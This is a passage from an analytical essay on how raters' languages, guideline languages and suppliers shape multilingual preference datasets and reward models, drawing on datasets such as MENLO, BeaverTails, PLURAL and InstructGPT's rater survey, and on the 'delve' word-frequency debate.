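ShareGPT contains conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, and WildChat is more recent. Wang and colleagues suspect that early users kept their requests simple in languages that ChatGPT handled badly. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels look like those for the other Scale AI parts. The supplier is therefore a better explanation than the age of the prompts, although programming questions may have been hard even when questions in Korean were easy.

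The labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier English-only dataset from the same team, also cluster near a tie, so mild labels don't require a second language. Since the supplier changed along with the language, nobody can tell from these data whether English guidelines made the multilingual raters more cautious. It would help separate the effects of supplier and language if some of Translated's raters judged English responses, or if Scale AI recruited Korean raters.

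The code part offers a rough test of whether second-language raters are more hesitant. About 36% of its raters lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland, compared with 89% for the general part. A fifth were in India and 15% in Egypt. Many of them had probably learned English as a second language, yet the code labels were as firm as those in the general part and agreed equally well. This is weak evidence about tone, because raters can judge code by whether it works, and a rater's country is an imperfect guide to their first language.

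The lower kappa in the multilingual part may simply reflect the milder labels. Kappa compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, and chance produces less when most scores are close together. For the version that Wang and colleagues used, and assuming that raters use the scale in the same way, the relationship is

κ = 1 − D / (2σ²)

where D is the average squared difference between two raters' scores and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Solving for D gives

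General: D = 2 × 2.04² × (1 − 0.896) = 0.87

Multilingual: D = 2 × 1.70² × (1 − 0.857) = 0.83

So two raters in the multilingual part typically differed by about as much as two in the general part. This calculation is approximate because the published standard deviations are for the combined label, not individual raters' scores. It also covers only the scores that remained after filtering, which limited how far two raters' scores could differ in either part.

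### Shorter reasons and less weight on length

The written reasons are a rough test of Dias Costa's prediction that people give thinner reasons in a second language. The multilingual raters wrote reasons averaging 144 characters, compared with 228 in the general part, and mentioned correctness, clarity and helpfulness less often.

However, the multilingual responses were also 33% shorter, at 1,157 characters against 1,734. The reasons were 37% shorter, so little of the difference is left to attribute to language. Part of the gap in response length comes from Chinese and Korean scripts, which fit more meaning into each character, so the raters may have had just as much to write about. The supplier could also have asked for shorter reasons. A better test would compare reasons that the same people wrote in English and in their first language.

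The labels also provide evidence about the worry that second-language raters will favor long answers because length is easy to judge. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the three English parts, then tested both on a benchmark in which one of two responses contains a deliberate error. When both responses were concise, both models chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model and 78.3% for the multilingual-trained model.

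Raters who probably worked from English guidelines thus gave length less weight than raters who mostly lived in English-speaking countries, at least in the general and science parts. If working in a second language made raters rely more on length, we would expect the opposite. But the suppliers, prompts and responses also differed, so the result doesn't show that a second language makes raters rely less on length. Most raters in the first group were also presumably judging responses in their first language, and raters who find the responses themselves hard to read have more reason to rely on length.

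Despite less attention to length, the multilingual labels were not better for every purpose. A chatbot the researchers trained with the English reward model scored 9.24 out of 10 on a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, while one trained with the multilingual reward model scored 8.81.

The dataset provides little evidence about the foreign-language effect, because it excludes the cases in which a weaker emotional reaction in a second language would be most likely to change a label. The researchers removed profanity, harmful content and stereotypes before raters saw the responses, and raters had to skip requests for medical or legal advice.

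### How filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues attribute their high kappas partly to their rule of keeping the three closest scores and removing a comparison if even those differed by more than two points.

Suppose five raters judge the two replies in the dinner invitation example. Positive scores favor the warmer Response B, and negative scores favor the blunt Response A. The raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2.

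| | All five raters | Three closest |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| Label after rounding | Tie | B is better |
| Average difference between two raters | 2.2 points | 0.67 points |
| Pairs of raters who prefer the same response | 4 out of 10 | 3 out of 3 |

With all five scores, the raters are split and the label is a tie, which Wang and colleagues would leave out when training a reward model. Filtering removes the scores of the two raters who preferred A, and the remaining raters all agree that B is better.

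Selecting raters by how well they agree inflates agreement. When five raters only choose between A and B, at least three must choose the same response, so a developer who keeps the three who agree best will always find perfect agreement, even if every rater tosses a coin. Without this selection, three raters tossing coins would be unanimous only a quarter of the time. The inflation is smaller when raters score the strength of their preference, because three raters who prefer the same response can still differ about how much better it is.

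The number of raters per comparison also affects measured agreement. If a comparison has only three raters, the developer has no outliers to discard. A language in which most comparisons had five raters would therefore show higher agreement than one in which most had three, even if the raters were equally good.

Filtering is reasonable when the outlier is a rater who skipped half the response, but it does more harm when Korean raters really do disagree about whether a short refusal is rude. Wang and colleagues remove comparisons with wide disagreement because they take it as a sign that the comparison was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Comparisons about tone are likely to be among those removed most often. Publishing agreement for each language before and after filtering would show how much the filter raised it.

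### Comparing agreement between languages

*MENLO* allows a rough check on whether English rubrics make second-language raters less consistent. If every rater read the rubrics in English, those who judged British and Australian English were reading in their first language, while most of the others were not. They agreed with one another no better than the other raters did. Alpha was 0.83 for British English and 0.81 for Australian English, compared with 0.83 for Korean, 0.82 for Japanese and 0.85 for Swahili. Across all the languages with published figures, it ranged only from 0.79 to 0.85.

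A misread rubric would probably matter most for localized tone, because localized tone includes politeness. Raters agreed less on localized tone than on general tone in both Korean, where alpha fell from 0.86 to 0.80, and Australian English, where it fell further, from 0.89 to 0.81.

So if raters used English rubrics, these do not seem to have added much random error. The raters could still have misread the guidelines in the same way, which agreement cannot reveal. The hired experts are only a limited safeguard against this, since they trained on the same guidelines and English examples.

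Whitehouse and colleagues also report a pilot in five languages that team members spoke. Even the researchers struggled to agree about localized tone. They then rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new tool for raters. The table gives the share of paired ratings for localized tone that differed by no more than one point.

| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
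| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
| German | 74% | 92% |
| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |
| Overall | 75% | 84% |

Clearer guidelines probably helped, but the prompts and the tool changed at the same time, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the guidelines. They evidently didn't help everywhere, because agreement in Italian fell by eight points. Agreement about local facts also stayed at 78% between the pilot and the final dataset, which covered more languages. Clearer guidelines don't help a rater who doesn't know whether a claim about a local holiday is true.

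The final 84% is a much easier standard to meet than the dataset's alpha of 0.84, despite the similar number, because it doesn't correct for chance as alpha does. Two people who choose scores from 1 to 5 at random will land within one point of each other 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs meet that test.

Whitehouse and colleagues compare *MENLO* with Pariksha, a 2024 dataset in ten Indian languages with 200 prompts that people wrote for it. Pariksha's raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to judge whether responses contained invented facts, did the task well and used acceptable language. Their agreement was much lower, at 0.54.

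Indian languages probably don't explain Pariksha's lower agreement, because *MENLO* raters reached an alpha of 0.83 in Hindi, 0.82 in Marathi and 0.85 in Gujarati. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that Pariksha used only broad categories, whereas their own rubrics describe each score in detail. The detail may have helped raters agree, but the two projects also used different scales, prompts and chatbots. Detailed criteria can also increase agreement by leading raters to apply the rubric writers' tastes instead of their own.

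### How judges trained on these labels compare with people

Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could reproduce the *MENLO* labels. Each judge scored two responses side by side, and it matched the human raters if it favored the same response or if both gave a tie. Eight general models, including GPT-4.1, matched the human result in 50% to 59% of comparisons. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on the labels did best, at 62.6%.

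The researchers describe the trained judges as comparable to human raters, and by alpha they are. Another version of Llama 4 Scout reached an alpha of 0.90 with the human scores but matched the human preference only 61% of the time. Giving a 4 where people gave a 3 lowers alpha only slightly, but the same error can reverse a close comparison. A developer who wants a judge to choose between responses should therefore check how often it picks the one people preferred.

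One of their experiments helps show whether English labels can replace local ones. They trained a small judge model, Qwen3-4B, on either the labels from all 47 varieties or only the English labels, then tested it on all 47. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge matched the human preference.

| Quality | No training | All 47 varieties | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 55.9% | 61.9% | 55.3% |
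| Tone | 66.8% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Localized tone | 60.5% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Localized factuality | 42.9% | 38.9% | 41.8% |

For general tone, the choice of labels hardly mattered. For localized tone, training on labels from every variety improved the judge by seven points, while training on English labels made it slightly worse than no training. One would expect this if people in different countries broadly agree on what makes a response helpful and engaging, but not on what counts as polite or funny.

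The English judge was also trained on far less data, about a twelfth of the total, so some of its disadvantage could come from the amount of data rather than the language. Training another judge on an equally small sample from all 47 varieties would separate the two effects. None of the training helped with local facts, and Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges may need to search for those.

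The researchers then used a trained judge as a reward model for a chatbot and compared the chatbot's answers before and after training. In ten languages, an LLM judge preferred the new answers 69.7% of the time and the old ones 9.6% of the time. Human raters also preferred the new answers overall, by 55.7% to 35.2%, but they chose the old ones more than three times as often as the judge did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges reward a caricature of how native speakers write. If so, a developer who relied on the judge alone could train a chatbot to be excessively polite in Korean and see no sign of the problem in the scores.

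### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as information about what people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so developers can see how opinion divides as well as what the majority chose. About 44% of the labels come with a written explanation.

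The research began with a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each. Participants read the prompts and responses in a local language, in versions that professional translators had prepared. Three of the four responses differed in the values they expressed. For instance, a person who writes about a loss might prefer comfort that draws on religious faith or advice that does not.

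Preferences in the survey varied widely within every country, so two Italian raters may disagree because they want different things, even if both understood their instructions perfectly. A study of guideline language would need large groups to distinguish the effect of language from this ordinary variation. India may be a convenient place to run one, because the survey's participants there read either Hindi or English. A researcher who assigned the language at random could compare people from the same country.

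Such a study would also need responses that differ in ways relevant to its question. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that chatbots' answers varied much less than people's preferences. When they sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses that reflected diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

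In the dinner invitation example, if a chatbot's two drafts are both warm and apologetic, raters can't show that they would have preferred a blunt one. The labels from raters with English and Korean guidelines would then look the same, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the guideline language doesn't affect judgments of tone.

Earlier datasets had less varied responses or a narrower group of raters. PRISM (2024) drew on people in 75 countries and focused on conversations about values, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that its responses were too similar for standard training methods to learn some of the main differences in values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States or Britain. OpenAssistant (2023) was the only multilingual dataset among the general-purpose ones that Wang and colleagues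 compared with their own. They consider its quality low, partly because it relied on volunteers with few checks on their work.

### Preferences from a survey instead of raters

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the question of guideline language in *PLURAL* by not using raters. The dataset contains about 500,000 comparisons based on the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in 92 countries face to face about subjects such as family, work and religion. The survey's organizers translate the questions into widely spoken languages. For the dataset's first release, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.

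A language model receives one person's answers to a group of related questions, along with details such as their age and education. It then writes a chatbot request and two responses, one that fits the person's answers and one that conflicts with them. The respondent never sees either response, so a Japanese respondent can't misread an English rubric. However, the model might misjudge which response that person would like.

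Agarwal and colleagues checked how much information this process preserved in five countries. A simple classifier correctly identified a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. The comparisons lost some of the differences between countries but kept most of them.

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare responses from chatbots with and without this training. The evaluators judged the trained chatbot's responses to be more typical of their country's values. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the two chatbots differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller in everyday use. The judgments also don't show whether the evaluators would want the more typical responses from a chatbot.

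Agarwal and colleagues kept all of the generated comparisons in English so that differences in wording between languages would not obscure differences in values. This makes the dataset useful for teaching a chatbot how much weight people in Japan give to family or work. It can't be used to teach the chatbot which of two Japanese sentences turns down a manager's invitation more tactfully, because it contains no Japanese sentences and nobody asked the respondents about any.

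## What AI developers disclose about their non-English raters

To judge whether the guideline language affected a chatbot, an outsider would need to know which languages its raters grew up with, how well they read English and which language their guidelines were in. OpenAI's 2022 account of its raters is fairly detailed but still leaves much open.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. The paper gives their nationalities as percentages, which fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Canada, India and Zimbabwe.

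OpenAI describes its raters as "mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia". This description could cover both a Filipino who grew up with English and a Bangladeshi who learned it at school. OpenAI's survey of these raters asked about nationality, ethnicity, age, gender and education, but not first language. Filipinos made up 30% of respondents in a survey for an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), so people who may have learned English as a second language have contributed labels since the early days of training on preference data.

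A language classifier identified 96% of the InstructGPT data as English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or higher. At 99%, about 1,100 of the roughly 110,000 items would be in other languages. OpenAI generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but raters sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A rater working this way can check whether an answer is on topic but is unlikely to notice if it is rude.

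OpenAI selected raters using four criteria, none of which was a language test. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which responses were better, and they reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which would have been difficult for anyone with weak written English.

All 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. This is weak evidence that they understood the guidelines as OpenAI intended, because a rater who takes "direct" to mean blunt can still find the instruction clear. A second label might have exposed some individual misreadings, but most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor.

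OpenAI also recruited a separate group of raters who produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's responses about as strongly as the original raters did. But they came from the same suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of what people with other language backgrounds would prefer.

The guidelines asked raters to think beyond the United States, such as by not assuming that "football" means American football. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, raters had to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This lets raters use their own taste, and people in Manila and Chicago may expect different manners from an assistant, however well they read English.

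OpenAI acknowledged that its contractors did not represent everyone who would use the models, and that the labels depended partly on the instructions and on who gave them. It also called for more research on how different instructions affect the labels.

### Raters for other languages

Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that linguists and native speakers wrote data for its multilingual training, but their work made up only 2.4% of the multilingual examples used in fine-tuning. The rest came from existing language tasks (44.2%), translated reasoning problems (34.6%) and model-written answers that Meta filtered (18.8%).

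These were examples for the chatbot to imitate, not preference labels. But a reward model helped select the filtered answers. If that model had learned mostly from English labels, the preferences of people who judged English text could have influenced how the chatbot writes in Hindi or Thai.

Cohere trained *Command A* (2025) to work in 23 languages, using "internal and external multilingual annotators" whom it describes as expertly trained. In describing their work, Cohere does not say whether they took a language test or what language their guidelines were in. Knowing how many were internal would also help, because an employee can more easily ask a colleague what an English criterion means.

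Cohere also had reward models choose the best of several answers in each language. Human evaluators found that answers from language models could match or beat the human-written ones in many multilingual datasets. If that is generally true, developers have less reason to pay native speakers to write answers, and native speakers will influence chatbots mainly by judging answers.

*Aya Model* (2024) gives more detail about the people who compared an earlier multilingual model's responses and rated their harmfulness. They had to have native or professional proficiency, which they reported themselves and nobody tested. A professional-level speaker might have been judging politeness in a second language. Cohere paid these evaluators 30 Canadian dollars an hour, its standard rate for highly complex tasks. Their judgments were used to measure the model's quality, not to train it.

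Wang and colleagues report where their multilingual raters live (12.9% are in China and 7.1% in South Korea, for example), but a rater's country does not show how well they read English.

A project that serves one country can avoid some of these problems. The consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, recruited some of its raters through the company KODA.AI. Candidates completed sample tasks, such as rating responses for factuality and safety, and everyone went through a calibration phase before starting. A Polish consortium has little reason to write guidelines in English for people judging Polish responses. A global developer would have to repeat this work for every language.

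The consortium gave all controversial or toxic prompts to staff at the research institute NASK who had extra training. This protected the other raters from distressing material. It also meant that a small group made the judgments that people are most likely to disagree about.

### English responses judged in Beijing

Chinese researchers have published large datasets in which people who probably grew up speaking Chinese judged English responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) describes more than 360,000 comparisons of responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The supplier, AIJet Data, chose 70 full-time raters from a pool of about 200. They earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage.

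All the raters had passed the College English Test, a national exam for university students in China. The exam has more than one level, and the paper does not specify which one they passed. It also does not give their first language or the language of the guidelines they used.

The published guidelines are in English, but one phrase suggests they were translated from Chinese. They acknowledge that it is safe for a response to be a "non-stick pan" and simply refuse to answer. The Chinese term for a non-stick pan, *buzhanguo*, is also slang for someone who avoids responsibility. An English writer would probably have written "evasive". If the raters used a Chinese original, they read the guidelines in their first language while rating responses in their second.

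Chinese guidelines would not have helped a rater who didn't recognize an English insult. The published version warns that slurs and slang "are not necessarily foul language", so raters have to work out which ones are. Second-language raters would probably have trouble with this, since Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels missed more personal attacks.

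Some differences from American labels could come from the rules themselves. The guidelines classify encouraging users to take part in demonstrations under violence and incitement. An American rater might understand that rule and still object to it. A researcher comparing these labels with American ones could therefore mistake a difference in policy for an effect of the raters' English.

The raters and researchers initially disagreed so often that the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Over two months, agreement between them rose from 60–70% to about 90%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the rise to replacing one broad judgment of harm with yes-or-no questions about 14 categories. Simple questions may especially help people working in a second language, because they leave less to interpret. But native speakers might have improved just as much, since deciding what counts as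 a harmless answer to a harmful question is difficult in any language.

Raters agreed much less when they compared responses than when they labeled a single response as safe or unsafe. The table shows the published agreement rates, corrected for chance with the kappa formula. Chance agreement is calculated from the published shares of safe and unsafe labels for single responses, and from an assumed equal chance of each response winning for comparisons.

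| Judgment | Agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Which response is more helpful | 62.4% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Which response is less harmful | 60.9% | 50% | 0.22 |

Raters' weak English could have contributed to the low agreement on comparisons, but so could the similarity of the responses being compared. The same small model wrote every response in the dataset's first release.

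A related project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), also kept 70 of about 200 candidates and required high proficiency in English. Early discussions suggested that raters might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are both helpful and harmful. The researchers wrote two guides to explain the distinctions, with examples of the harm categories.

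The follow-up dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), used 28 full-time raters who had experience annotating text for commercial language models. The paper does not mention an English test. The raters had a new form of help from GPT-4, which suggested a harm category and severity for each response and explained its reasoning before they made their own decisions.

Such explanations could help someone who doesn't know an English idiom, but they could also lead every rater to the same mistake. GPT-4 also did the first quality check. It inspected 20% of the labels, and a batch was sent back if fewer than 80% passed. Raters therefore had a reason to adopt GPT-4's label even when they were right to disagree. Human inspectors checked the batches that passed, but they would not have seen a rater's original label if the rater had already changed it to match GPT-4's.

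Two rules in the guidelines may have reduced how much the raters' English affected their labels. When two responses gave the same information, raters had to prefer the shorter one, which discouraged them from treating length as a sign of quality. They also had to set aside comparisons that depended only on personal taste. This makes the labels more consistent, but it removes many of the comparisons about tone where a language effect would be easiest to find.

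### What the entry tests can detect

Meta tested the language skills of prospective raters for *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates had 50 minutes to complete three sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and needed 90% on the first section to continue. Further tests compared their judgments with those of Meta's own team.

| Project | Check of language skills | Required agreement with the researchers |
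|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | None among the selection criteria | About 75% |
| *Llama 2* | Grammar, reading and writing | 80% on one test, at least 27 of 31 questions on another |
| Ji and colleagues | College English Test | 90% |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Fluency in the response language | 80% |

A language test can exclude people who can't follow the text, but it may not reveal how those who pass understand a particular word in the guidelines. A test of agreement gives better evidence of this because it shows whether raters apply the guidelines as the researchers do. But a rater could answer four of Meta's 31 questions differently from the researchers and still pass. If "direct" mattered in only three of the 31 questions, every candidate could misread it in all three and still be hired.

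A developer needs to check two languages for raters who judge Korean responses under English guidelines. A certificate of fluency in Korean shows that they can judge the responses, but not that they understand the guidelines. For raters who judge English responses, the College English Test, a university exam, covers the language of both the responses and any English guidelines, but passing it does not show that a rater can tell when an English sentence is condescending.

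### "Delve" and raters in Africa

One popular theory holds that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because of raters in Africa. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* cites a 2024 column by Alex Hern in *The Guardian* for the hypothesis that these words are more common in the raters' varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. The theory is right only if the words are more common in African English, enough raters come from Africa, and those raters prefer the words more than other raters do.

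This theory concerns varieties of English rather than second-language raters. Many Nigerians and Kenyans grow up with English, and both countries have established varieties with their own conventions, as Britain and the United States do. If "delve" is ordinary formal English to a rater in Lagos, preferring it reflects a difference in taste between that rater and some users, not a mistake.

The first step of the theory has little support. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which contains about a million words for most varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety. But a search of samples this small could miss a real difference in rare words, because if a word appears five times in one sample and ten times in another, chance could easily explain the gap.

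It is also unclear how many raters were African. OpenAI's InstructGPT survey had one Zimbabwean respondent and no Nigerians or Kenyans, but it covered only part of one early team. Juzek and Ward cite a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Such work can consist of labeling harmful text rather than choosing between responses, so it would not necessarily teach a chatbot which words the workers prefer.

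There is better evidence that preference training spreads these words, whoever the raters are. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama, one with preference training and one without. Per million words, the version without it used "underscore" about four times and "nuanced" 0.6 times, while the version with it used "underscore" 125 times and "nuanced" 51 times. The versions also differed in other training, such as learning to follow instructions, but Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause.

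Their earlier paper measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted scientific abstracts. The version without preference training predicted human-written abstracts slightly better than ones rewritten by ChatGPT. The version with preference training predicted the ChatGPT rewrites much better than the human-written abstracts. Something in the later training had evidently moved Llama toward a style like ChatGPT's, although Llama and ChatGPT came from different companies.

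None of this shows that the raters' variety of English was responsible. In Juzek and Ward's main experiment, 90% of the participants were from Africa, and they chose the abstract with more of the typical words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.10. With the illustrative penalty of 0.1 used earlier, an idealized version of reinforcement learning would still multiply the odds of the favored style by about 2.6. The effect would be the same if raters in Ohio had an equally slight preference.

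A comparison with another country would need to be large. Suppose British participants had no preference at all, so that they chose each abstract half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.024² ≈ 6,800

ratings from each group, assuming that the ratings are independent. Juzek and Ward had 4,039 in total. If British participants chose the typical words 51% of the time, the number needed would rise to about 20,000 per group.

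The experiments give no evidence that participants liked the most notorious words. In the main experiment, participants chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. In the earlier study in India, participants rejected abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence about 58% of the time. If people now associate these words with chatbots, current experiments can't show what the people who trained the early chatbots preferred.

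Age could also explain the preference. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, so training may have amplified their generation's habits. Juzek and Ward also suggest that rushed raters use certain words as a shortcut to judge a text, but their experiment was poorly suited to testing this because it paid $15 an hour and excluded people who answered too fast or failed the attention checks. The analysis left out 187 of the 400 participants, possibly including those most likely to judge an abstract by its vocabulary.

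### Google's search raters

In an older precedent, Google says more than 10,000 people worldwide evaluate search results under a common set of guidelines. Some of their tasks are side-by-side comparisons, similar to those used to collect preference data. The public guidelines are in English, but a rater in Seoul may work from a translation.

A heading in *General Guidelines* (2019) states that raters must represent people in their "rating locale". A Korean rater therefore has to apply Google's common definition of a good result while considering what people in Korea want from a search. In Coyne's terms, the rater both extends the designers' judgments and reports what local people prefer.

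*Search quality rater guidelines* (2022) gives the example of someone in Singapore searching for Barack Obama. An English Wikipedia page counts as very helpful because English is an official language there and the most widely used, so the rating depends on what people in Singapore can read. Wang and colleagues require raters to assume that every user is fluent in English, so their raters cannot make this kind of local judgment.
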